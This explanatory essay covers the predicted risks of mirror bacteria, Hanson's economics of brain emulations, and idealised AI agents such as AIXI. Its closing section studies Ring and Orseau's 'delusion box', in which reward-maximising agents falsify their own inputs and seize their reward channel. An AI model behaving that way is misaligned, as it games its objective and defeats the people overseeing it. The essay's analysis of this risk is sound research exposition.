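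| Cat qubits | About 100 years between bit flips, or one hour with twice as many qubits | 44 minutes between bit flips |

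## Deriving side effects from one defining property: mirror bacteria

A modeller can often work out a capability's side effects without knowing how anyone would achieve it. The modeller assumes that the capability exists and asks which existing processes depend on its defining property being different. Tsiolkovsky predicted weightlessness in a coasting spacecraft in one step. Working out the side effects of mirror bacteria takes many more steps, but they all belong to chemistry, medicine and ecology, so they are easier to check than consequences that depend on markets and human choices.

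Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes whose molecules are all mirror images of those in ordinary life. Nobody has made one. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued against creating them, and a 299-page technical report gave the detailed reasoning. The 38 scientists thought the capability was at least ten years away.

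### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, a property called *chirality*, or handedness. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares the two forms to a left and a right glove, which have the same parts but don't fit the same hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each molecule. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. Molecules that are identical to their mirror images, such as ammonium and phosphate, are *achiral*.

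Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* explains that the two forms of a handed molecule melt at the same temperature and dissolve equally well in water. They behave differently only when they meet other handed molecules. A cell with every molecule reversed should therefore live and grow exactly like the original, as long as everything it meets is either achiral or reversed too. Chemists have confirmed this for individual molecules, including some mirror enzymes, but for a whole cell it is an inference. On that inference, the modeller can assume that a mirror bacterium in isolation behaves like the ordinary strain, and only has to work out how it would interact with ordinary life.

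The geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis once drew a reassuring conclusion from the same property. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, their book *Regenesis* presented mirror life as a self-contained system that would not affect other organisms and that industry could use without worrying about infection or decay. Church and Regis had seen that mirror life could make little use of ordinary life, and had treated ordinary life's inability to infect or digest it as a convenience. But that inability also means that nothing would keep mirror life in check. Church later co-wrote the warning with 37 others.

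### From handedness to danger

Most bacteria in nature die about as fast as they multiply. Viruses called bacteriophages kill many of them, single-celled predators eat others, and rival microbes poison them with antibiotics. All three mostly depend on molecules whose shapes fit together. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to read its genes, but a mirror bacterium could not read ordinary DNA. A predator might swallow a mirror bacterium, but the predator's enzymes could not digest the reversed proteins. Most natural antibiotics would not fit their mirrored targets.

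Immune systems also depend on molecules fitting together. Receptors on human cells recognise molecules that are common on the surface of microbes and trigger an immune response, but they would probably miss most of the mirror versions. Without that trigger, the slower part of the immune system, which makes antibodies, might never start. This part also needs enzymes to cut up the microbe's proteins so that cells can display the pieces, and those enzymes cannot easily cut mirror proteins.

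Bacteria often get into the body through tiny breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system normally clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead keep multiplying until their numbers killed the host. Other animals and plants also recognize microbes by the handedness of their molecules, so the same mirror bacterium might infect a very wide range of species.

The property would also put the bacterium at a disadvantage. Most sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, so it would have to live mainly on achiral nutrients. Cooper and Sweere, who work on these risks, review the evidence for each step in *Microbial Primer* (2026).

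| Step | Known from experiment | Inferred or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria could feed themselves | Ordinary *E. coli* can live on achiral nutrients, and some soils, fresh water and body tissues contain enough of them | Inferred: a mirror strain could do the same in the wild |
| Other microbes would not break them down | Mirror DNA was still readable after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted a day | Inferred: whole cells would have similar protection |
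| The immune system would largely miss them | Mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies | Inferred: the response to a whole mirror cell would fail too |
| Infections could be fatal | Some inherited immune deficiencies kill 40% or more of patients despite treatment | Inferred by analogy: mirror bacteria would evade more defences than either of the deficiencies compared disables |
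| They would get out and survive | Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have accidents | Assumed: someone would eventually make a hardy strain |

The last assumption matters because the first mirror bacteria would probably be too fragile to live outside a laboratory. Cooper and Sweere expect this to change before long. Adamala and colleagues say they cannot rule out a mirror bacterium that spreads through many ecosystems and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, though they do not estimate how likely this is.

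### Slow growth against fewer deaths

Mirror bacteria might not get enough food when competing with better-fed ordinary bacteria. In *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), Pla-Mauri, Maull and colleagues modelled what would happen if a few mirror bacteria arrived in an ecosystem of ordinary ones. In their simplest model, both kinds need the same scarce nutrient. Each strain multiplies at a rate of α times the amount of free nutrient and dies at a rate of δ.

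The ordinary bacteria multiply until the free nutrient falls to δ/α, where their growth only just replaces their deaths. The mirror strain has to grow at that same nutrient level. Writing n for the natural strain and m for the mirror strain, its growth rate there is α(m) × δ(n)/α(n), and it spreads only if this is greater than δ(m). Rearranging gives:

α(m)/δ(m) > α(n)/δ(n)

A mirror strain that feeds half as well can therefore still spread if it dies less than half as fast.

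Another of their models includes handed nutrients. When bacteria die, a share s of their contents becomes achiral nutrients and the rest becomes ordinary handed ones. The mirror strain uses the handed ones with only a fraction g of the natural strain's efficiency. If the two strains are otherwise equally good at growing, the mirror strain spreads when:

δ(m)/δ(n) < s + g × (1 − s)

In some simulations, Pla-Mauri and colleagues set s to 0.1 and g to 0.5, which are round numbers rather than measurements. The limit is then 0.55, so the mirror strain must avoid more than 45% of the deaths that ordinary bacteria suffer. Changing g while keeping s at 0.1 shows how much the limit depends on diet.

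| Efficiency on ordinary handed nutrients (g) | Share of ordinary deaths the mirror strain must avoid |
|---|---|
| 90% | more than 9% |
| 50% | more than 45% |
| 10% | more than 81% |
| 0% | more than 90% |

These switching values also depend on s. If half of the recycled nutrients were achiral, a mirror strain that could not use any handed nutrients would need to avoid only half of the deaths.

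If both strains die at the same rate, the mirror strain always loses, because the right-hand side is less than 1 whenever g is. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* emphasised this result. The abstract of its first version called the widespread establishment of mirror organisms "highly unlikely", but a later abstract said only that mirror life "might face severe limitations".

In *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"*, Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) accept the models but reject this reading of them. Mirror bacteria are worrying because they would escape predators and viruses, and a model with equal death rates leaves that out. Once the models include a predator that eats only ordinary bacteria, the mirror strain can invade. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* treats this case as an exception that applies mainly to damaged ecosystems or unusually strong predators.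 Agashe and colleagues answer that viruses, predators and rival microbes often cause most bacterial deaths in surface waters, living soils and other nutrient-rich places.

Agashe and colleagues are right that the mirror strain's failure under equal death rates cannot show that it would fail in the sea or the soil, because that assumption makes invasion harder than it would really be. But their reply doesn't show that it would succeed there either. That depends on how many deaths it would avoid and how well it could feed in each habitat, so the outcome could differ between a pond and a desert.

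Pla-Mauri and colleagues also argue that if mirror life could survive alongside ordinary life, some might already exist. Agashe and colleagues reply that it never had a way to start, because evolution works in small steps and can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once. If so, we would expect to find no mirror life whether or not it could survive, so its absence is little evidence either way. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* (2026), the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall raise the possibility that some exists among the many microbes nobody has managed to grow. That would be reassuring, since the rest of life would evidently be coping with it, but they stress that there is no evidence that any exists.

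### Could mirror bacteria infect anyone?

The British government's scientific advisers noted that a mirror bacterium's reversed structure could help it avoid the immune system but could also hinder infection, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Ordinary pathogens stick to cells, enter them and damage tissue using specialised molecules that have to fit the host's molecules, so the mirror versions would probably fail.

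Cooper and Sweere accept this, but point out that a bacterium doesn't need such tools if it enters through a cut and meets little resistance. Blood and other tissues contain some achiral nutrients, so even slow growth could eventually cause a serious infection. This argument holds only if the immune response is very weak, because a slow-growing pathogen without specialised tools would be much less dangerous to a host that could still kill it at a moderate rate.

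Some defences would still work. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coat made of right-handed amino acids, and Imperiale and Casadevall describe a vaccine that produced antibodies against the coat and helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. They think the body could not mount its usual, stronger antibody response to mirror proteins, because that response requires cutting the proteins up. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) lists other defences that depend less on handedness, including some antimicrobial peptides and part of the complement system, a group of blood proteins that attack microbes. Macrophages, the immune cells that engulf invaders, can swallow latex beads and asbestos without recognising them, but it remains uncertain whether they and similar cells could swallow and kill mirror bacteria.

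How much these defences would help depends on how they are connected. Suppose the body has four defences, each with an independent 50% chance of working against a mirror bacterium. If any one of them is enough to stop an infection, the body has a 94% chance of stopping it. If all four have to work, because each one triggers the next, the chance is only 6%. Real immune systems contain both arrangements, so testing each part separately can't show how well they would work together.

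### Using symmetry to test the argument safely

Reflecting a whole experiment in a mirror should not change its result, so researchers can test parts of the argument without making a mirror bacterium. They can give mirror nutrients to an ordinary bacterium to find out how well a mirror bacterium would grow on ordinary nutrients. They can also try the mirror image of an antibiotic on an ordinary bacterium to find out whether the antibiotic itself would kill a mirror bacterium.

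*Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* reports a test of this kind with chloramphenicol and three other antibiotics. In the same study, mice made strong antibodies after receiving fragments of mirror protein attached to a carrier and mixed with a substance that stimulates the immune system. Reviewers considered these observations solid but thought the paper extrapolated too far from them. The added substance activated the immune system, which a mirror bacterium might never do, so the experiment shows that antibodies can recognise mirror molecules but not that an infection would produce them. Researchers can also run tests without living things, as in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*, which used computer models of molecules to find out how well existing antibiotics would bind.

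Several measurements could weaken the case for alarm. For the ecological models, the most useful would be the share of bacterial deaths in each habitat that depends on handedness. If that share were well below the switching value in most habitats, mirror bacteria would have trouble spreading. They would also have trouble if predators could digest mirror proteins or if ordinary nutrients were toxic to mirror cells, though the limited tests so far have found such toxicity only at concentrations higher than those in nature. For infection, researchers could measure how well immune cells swallow and destroy material that carries mirror molecules. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes a workshop where participants suggested testing an agreed set of mirror components in animals or in organoids (small laboratory-grown versions of organs).

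Symmetry cannot replace a test of the whole immune system. Infecting an ordinary mouse with a mirror bacterium is equivalent to infecting a mirror mouse with an ordinary bacterium, but there are no mirror mice in which to run that test.

### What the analysis changed

Most of the 38 authors were sceptical at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of their colleagues had spent years working towards the technology they were now warning against. According to the GGR Newsletter, Adamala stopped her work on creating mirror life and decided not to renew a large grant for it. Researchers who give up their own projects can still be wrong about the biology, but they have no obvious professional reason to exaggerate the danger.

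The US National Academies held their workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports discussion of the risks. Its participants did not try to reach a consensus. One said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, and another asked for a research programme to narrow the disagreement between experts. According to kz24.news, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in 2026 that mirror cells able to reproduce could in some scenarios spread through people or the environment, with potentially catastrophic results. Researchers and regulators met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

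*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, goes furthest, taking the scientists' assessment as sufficient reason to plan for prevention. It recommends that the United States work with other scientific powers, especially China, and promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country is doing so.

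### Acting on a harm that nobody can safely test

Regulators usually wait for evidence of harm before adjusting the rules. Kalra and colleagues argue that this would fail for mirror life, because it might be impossible to contain after the first successful experiment. Medicines might save some patients, but Adamala and colleagues see no way to use countermeasures throughout the world's oceans, soils and wildlife.

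Good laboratories reduce the risk of escape but do not remove it. If 20 laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for 50 years, and each had a one in 1,000 chance per year of letting some escape, the chance of at least one escape would be 63%. Most escaped bacteria might die out, but a single population that established itself could be permanent. Researchers could make the bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, which would help against accidents but not against someone who deliberately left the safeguard out.

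Imperiale and Casadevall propose deciding whether to allow a dangerous experiment by asking whether it addresses a problem humanity must solve to protect itself from a significant threat, whether suitable experts have carefully weighed the benefits and risks, and whether anyone can minimise the risks. They developed this test for experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. Most research on mirror molecules passes, but they think creating mirror bacteria fails because other methods could supply the useful molecules and it is unclear how to make the work safe.

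Experiments support many steps in the case against mirror bacteria, the harm could be irreversible, and a narrow ban would have few downsides. This makes the case stronger than a general demand for proof of safety, which would stop far too much because someone can usually imagine a disaster that nobody has disproved. Researchers who make mirror molecules have the most reason to question whether a narrow ban would have few downsides.

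Mirror proteins last longer in the body than ordinary ones, which makes them attractive as drugs, but they are hard to produce in large amounts. Some scientists have therefore proposed using mirror cells as factories. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on meetings in Japan, describes hopes for new drugs, mirror silk and antibodies that resist digestion. One speaker there argued that creating mirror life would greatly speed up such work. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on most of this research, but they would prevent the production of some major components of a mirror cell and suggest considering whether to monitor purchases of certain mirror building blocks. Restrictions could affect chemists who do harmless work, depending on how broad governments make them. At the National Academies workshop, one participant called for clear milestones at which researchers would stop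 and reassess the risks, while another thought it was too early to choose specific measures.

Working out that something would be harmful can also tempt governments to create the thing they fear, as Frisch and Peierls urged Britain to do with the atomic bomb. It would be a mistake to apply their reasoning about deterrence to mirror bacteria, which could not be aimed at one country and would threaten whoever released them. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend openness over secrecy, so that no government starts a programme because it wrongly believes a rival has one.

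## Deriving economic consequences: brain emulation

The argument about mirror bacteria rested mostly on biology, but predicting what a capability would do to wages or property also requires a theory of how people would use it. One example is whole brain emulation, which would run a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimated what this would require, and the economist Robin Hanson has been working out its economic effects since the 1990s.

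### The computing power an emulation would need

A simulation reproduces a brain's outward behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal processes that cause it. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

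Emulating a brain would require a list of its parts, a map of their connections, and a rule for how each part responds to the others, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks. The hard question is how small the parts must be. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail. For most of them, they estimate the computing power needed by multiplying the number of parts, the operations needed to update one part, and the updates per second. Level 5, for example, divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments. Each needs 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, for a total of 10^22 operations per second.

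| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year when $1 million would buy this, as projected in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Firing of individual neurons | 10^18 | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10^25 | 2044–2087 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | 2111–2201 |

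The inputs listed for level 4 actually multiply to 10^19, but an error of ten times is small in this table.

A level of detail is sufficient for emulation only if the brain's larger-scale behaviour does not depend on anything finer. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, since a programmer can predict what a program will do without following the electric currents in the chip, but turbulent water does not, because small eddies affect large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation is infeasible if the brain also lacks scale separation.

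In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts thought that a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Those levels differ by a factor of ten million in computing power. Because the projections assume that computing gets ten times cheaper about every four to six years, this difference shifts the projected date by only 25 to 45 years. The faster projection has already failed, because it implied that $1 million would buy 10^18 operations per second by 2019. In 2025, SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* described Japan's Fugaku as one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Fugaku performs about 4 × 10^17 operations per second and cost far more than $1 million.

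### Brain maps and models in 2026

In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses (the junctions between neurons). A team that included Philip Shiu turned it into a working model. According to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, the map supplied only the connections and the number of synapses in each. The team gave every neuron the same firing threshold, because nobody can measure the threshold of each cell. When the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, the signal reaches the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, as it does in a real fly. Experiments on living flies confirmed some but not all of the model's other predictions.

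In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a brain model based on this work controlling a simulated fly that walks, cleans its head and eats. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking the map by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, but Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that newer methods could produce the whole map in about five years for $100 million. That is about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, mapping a human brain's 100 billion neurons would cost $140 billion, and probably more because human neurons are larger.

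Emulating a brain takes more than a map of it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has simultaneously recorded every firing of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and that researchers still don't know which biological details an emulation needs. Computers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but with very simplified neurons. Memory and the connections between chips now limit such simulations more than processing speed does, which is the quantity in the 2008 table.

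*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, November 2026) reported a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data. Such a model could reproduce the data well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

### Why cheap copying would lower pay

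Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately left out social consequences. A modeller can use the computing requirement and the price of computers to work out what an emulation would cost to run, but not how many copies people would make. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) supplies a theory of that number, in which somebody will make another copy as long as its earnings cover its costs and the copy would consider its life worth living.

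Suppose a million people do a job that pays $60,000 a year, and an emulation can do it equally well for $10,000 a year in running costs. The first copy earns $50,000 more than it costs, so there is a strong reason to make a second. Each extra worker lowers the pay slightly. If pay is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, four times as many workers halve it. Copying stops being worthwhile at 36 million workers, when pay has fallen to the $10,000 running cost.

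Total wages still rise, from $60 billion to $360 billion. In the simplest model of production that gives this square-root rule, the owners of land, buildings and machinery together earn as much as the workers, so their income also rises sixfold. But each person who lives on wages loses five-sixths of their income. Hanson therefore advised readers in 1994 to hold shares and property, so they would depend less on wages.

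The cost of scanning and training the first emulation hardly changes this result. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said that pay for each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus the cost of getting two productive emulations to compete. A $140 billion scan spread over 35 million copies would cost only $4,000 per copy.

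Hanson's argument also doesn't require most emulated people to want copies of themselves. Suppose most refuse to make copies for less than $30,000 a year. Copying will then stop at 4 million workers. If one equally capable person accepts $12,000, that person's copies will keep entering the job until it has 25 million workers, and most of the others will leave. Hanson concluded that the emulated population would soon consist mainly of people who value life even when it is hard, and that lenders would speed this up by looking for them. In Hanson (2016), *The Age of Em*, most wages go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people, and almost all pay falls to no more than about four times the cost of the hardware.

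The economic conclusion also depends on how detailed the emulation must be. If a level 4 emulation cost $10,000 a year to run, a level 5 emulation on the same hardware would need 10,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 million a year, so nobody would copy it to do a job that pays $60,000. Even a sixfold rise in the running cost would remove the incentive. The conclusion therefore holds only once computers are cheap enough to run whichever level turns out to be necessary.

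### One technology, five different wages

The running cost is the same in every row of the next table. Only the rule for making copies changes.

| Who decides how many copies to make | Workers | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes any | 1 million | $60,000 |
| The government licenses 3 million | 4 million | $30,000 |
| One company owns them all | 9 million | $20,000 |
| Emulated people decide, and the most willing accepts $12,000 | 25 million | $12,000 |
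| Anyone can make them without limit | 36 million | $10,000 |

With 3 million licences, each copy earns $20,000 more than it costs, so unlicensed copying would be very profitable. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson predicted a large black market unless governments enforced restrictions harshly worldwide. A $20,000 tax on each copy would keep pay the same and raise $60 billion a year. Hanson preferred taxes to bans because governments could use the money to compensate people who would otherwise lose out.

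A company that owned every copy would also limit their number, because each new copy would reduce what the others earned. If people had left the job, the company's profit would peak at $90 billion a year with 9 million copies, and it would make no profit with 36 million. Hanson expected some families of copies to limit their numbers for the same reason, but a rival family could undercut them.

If anything, assuming unlimited copying makes the estimate of pay too low. Taxes, licences and monopolies keep pay above the running cost, and without a subsidy pay cannot stay below it for long, because owners would switch their copies off. The $10,000 is therefore a lower limit on pay, but it falls as computers get cheaper. If their cost halves every two years, the limit will be $2,500 after four years, too little for a person to live on in a rich country.

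All five rows assume that copies do the same work as people. The result for people reverses if production needs both people and copies. Suppose that output is proportional to the square root of the product of the number of people and the number of copies, and that a million of each earn $60,000. Multiplying the number of copies by 36 still reduces their pay to $10,000, but human pay rises to $360,000, because each person now works with 36 times as many copies.

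### How fast the economy would grow

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, combined both effects in one model. While machines can do only a few jobs, they make human work more valuable and wages rise. Once they can do most jobs, wages fall with the price of computers, unless customers pay extra for services from a real person. The long-run growth rate in his simplest version is:

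growth = (general progress + human share × population growth + computer share × yearly fall in computer prices) / (1 − other capital's share − computer share)

The shares measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson set general progress at 1% a year, population growth at 1.5%, and the share of other capital at 0.5. He assumed computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. The last row of the table repeats the calculation with constant computer prices.

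| Case | Human share | Computer share | Yearly growth | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only assist people | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Some jobs remain for people only | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines can do every job | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines can do every job, but computer prices stay constant | 0 | 0.27 | 4.3% | 16 years |

The acceleration in this version therefore lasts only if computers keep getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant, output would jump while people built the machines and then grow at about today's rate. In another version Hanson tried, where technology improves with experience, reducing the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. A model this sensitive can show that very fast growth is possible, but not how fast it would be.

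Hanson's *The Age of Em* predicts that output would double every few weeks, partly by extrapolating from history. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years since industrialisation. The two transitions accelerated growth roughly 250-fold and 60-fold. If a third accelerated it by a similar factor, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months, though Hanson wrote "a week to a month". This is weak evidence because the extrapolation relies on only two past transitions.

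The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called the growth forecast the book's "single craziest claim". He argued on Econlib that zoning rules, scarce natural resources and any job that emulations do badly would slow growth, and said he would be amazed if the economy's growth rate even doubled. Hanson's formula leaves out land and permits, so it can't be used to answer this objection.

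### Would the workers be docile slaves?

Hanson defends his method by saying that he takes one assumption, that emulations are cheap, and applies what most experts in economics and other sciences already accept. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, partly because they are easier to analyse. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson says he is looking for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

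Caplan (2016) starts from the same technology and predicts that most emulations would in effect be docile slaves. Most people would feel little sympathy for software, so the law would not protect it. Owners would choose to copy obedient brains. They could find out what a worker was capable of by testing a few dozen copies under extreme threats, then punish any other copy that did worse.

In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he had found no research showing that docile or tortured workers do modern jobs best. He also pointed out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so people would volunteer only if they expected good treatment. Caplan answers that the evidence from modern workplaces comes from free workers, who can quit. He thinks fear of execution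 powerfully motivated Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did not have that option.

Neither Hanson nor Caplan has evidence about workers who can be copied and cannot leave, since Hanson's studies are of workers free to quit and Caplan's examples are of prisoners who could not be copied. Constant supervision would also be difficult. Peter McCluskey, one of Caplan's readers, noted that an owner who checked on fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for what they experienced as years.

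Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages, which gives a rough measure of how much depends on this dispute. Caplan judged the pages 80% wrong. Hanson set aside a few quibbles and misreadings and counted 12 disagreements among 19 claims. He attributed six of the disagreements, covering almost a third of the claims, to Caplan's view that emulations would be like robots in character.

Whether emulations are enslaved or free makes much less difference to pay. If a copy's work sells for $10,000 and the copy costs $10,000 to run, an owner gains almost nothing from enslaving it. *The Age of Em* makes the same point, and Hanson had already written in IEEE Spectrum that his economic conclusions hardly depend on whether the machines are slaves or free. But his predictions about how emulations would marry, vote and make friends do depend on it.

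The prediction of peace between people and emulations also depends on an assumption about how emulations would behave. Hanson expects people to keep their property and live off it, because emulations would rely on the same laws and have friends among humans. Caplan replies that emulations could live through thousands of years in one human year. If 100 generations passed in a year, and each had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 39%.

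### If other AI arrives first

Hanson presented emulation as what might happen if other AI turned out to be very hard to build. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In a talk about the book, Hanson said experienced AI researchers had told him that their field had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up. At that rate, covering all of it would take two to four centuries. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson acknowledged some readers' objection that AI would advance much faster and make emulations too slow and inefficient to matter.

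Those readers were right about the pace of AI. By late 2026, companies were using AI systems not copied from brains for a great deal of skilled work, while the most advanced whole-brain model that could control a body was of a fruit fly. An economy run by emulated people therefore looks unlikely to come first, but some of Hanson's conclusions don't depend on emulated people.

| Conclusion | What it depends on | Does it apply to other AI? |
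|---|---|---|
| Pay falls towards the cost of running a copy | Copies can replace workers, and competitors can make them freely | Yes |
| Training one worker is enough to supply millions | Exact copying | Yes |
| Income shifts from workers to owners | Falling pay and secure property | Yes |
| Workers who accept the lowest pay multiply fastest | Minds that want an income and can refuse to be copied | Only if the AI has such wishes and a say |
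| Copies form loyal families and work 12-hour days | Human psychology | No |

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the first conclusion without brain emulation. In his model, AI can do all economically valuable work, and wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. The same exception appears in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, which shows that wages can stay high even when production no longer needs people, if machines are good but imperfect substitutes for them.

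For AI systems other than brain emulations, the most relevant rows of the wage table are those in which companies or governments set the number of copies. An AI system has no minimum income unless its developer gives it one. If a few companies controlled all the capable systems and avoided undercutting one another, the price of the systems' work could stay well above the running cost. Competition between companies with similar systems would push the price down, regardless of any preferences the systems had.

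## Predicting the behaviour of future AI agents from idealised ones

Hanson assumed that emulated people would have human psychology, but nobody can assume that about an AI system that isn't a copy of a brain. Some researchers have instead written a mathematical definition of an *agent*, a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve something, and worked out how anything that fits the definition would behave.

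Muehlhauser and Hibbard made the case for this method in 2014. At the time, engineers mostly checked the safety of AI systems by testing them or proving facts about their code, and both methods require a particular system to examine. But some hazards might follow from a structure that many systems share, such as learning to maximise a reward, and researchers could find these before anyone built the systems. Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited a precedent from computer security, where Butler Lampson used theoretical models in 1973 to identify the problem of stopping a program from leaking the data it works on, which later research addressed. They admitted that they were stretching Drexler's idea of exploratory engineering, because their idealised agents might never lead to a useful design.

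### AIXI, an ideal reward maximiser

Their main example is AIXI, an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number called the reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its world and chooses each action as follows:

1. It lists every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards in response to its actions. Each program is a possible world.
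2. It gives each program a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds count for more.
3. It discards every program that contradicts what it has seen so far.
4. It works out which plan would earn the most total reward on average across the remaining worlds, and takes the first action in that plan.

Suppose that only two programs still fit the evidence, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%. It can press one of two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 under either program, while the right button gives nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. If AIXI has only one press, the left button is better, because the right one gives an average reward of 0.6.

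With ten presses, AIXI should try the right button first. If that button pays 3, AIXI keeps pressing it and collects 30. If it pays nothing, AIXI goes back to the left button and collects 9. The average is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, compared with 10 for always pressing left. AIXI explores here because what it learns can increase its later reward, although its definition contains no separate instruction to explore.

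AIXI takes the assumption of unlimited computing power further than Shannon's perfect chess player does. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that a program can only approach AIXI's choice in the limit, so no program is guaranteed to find it in a finite time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes such models as far from a blueprint. Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore rely on finite versions and say that the results they discuss don't need infinite computation. One rough approximation of AIXI has learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

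Two other idealisations matter more for predicting behaviour. AIXI pursues reward and nothing else, and it stands outside the world it acts on.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what AIXI-like agents would do if they could alter their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. As part of each action, the agent can program the box to replace the inputs coming from the world. They compared four agents that each try to maximise something different.

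| What the agent maximises | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its reward to the maximum at every step |
| Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Yes | It can show itself the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can feed itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of the world | Not consistently | The box hides the world it is trying to learn about |

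The argument for the reward maximiser takes a few lines. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, let P be the probability the agent gives to the box being real, and let r be the average reward it would earn honestly if the box is real. Using the box earns at least P, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Acting honestly earns at most P × r + (1 − P), even if the agent gets the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once:

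P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent needs to be 67% sure that the box is real if it earns 0.5 honestly, and 91% sure if it earns 0.9. Both assumptions make the box look worse than it is, so a real reward maximiser might start using it sooner. Ring and Orseau also assume that the agent can explore until it is as sure as it needs to be.

Researchers call this behaviour *wireheading*. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare it to that of rats in 1950s experiments, which pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains and stopped eating. According to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would seize control of its reward channel. Hutter guessed in 2012 that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, because doing so might kill it and end its rewards, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau.

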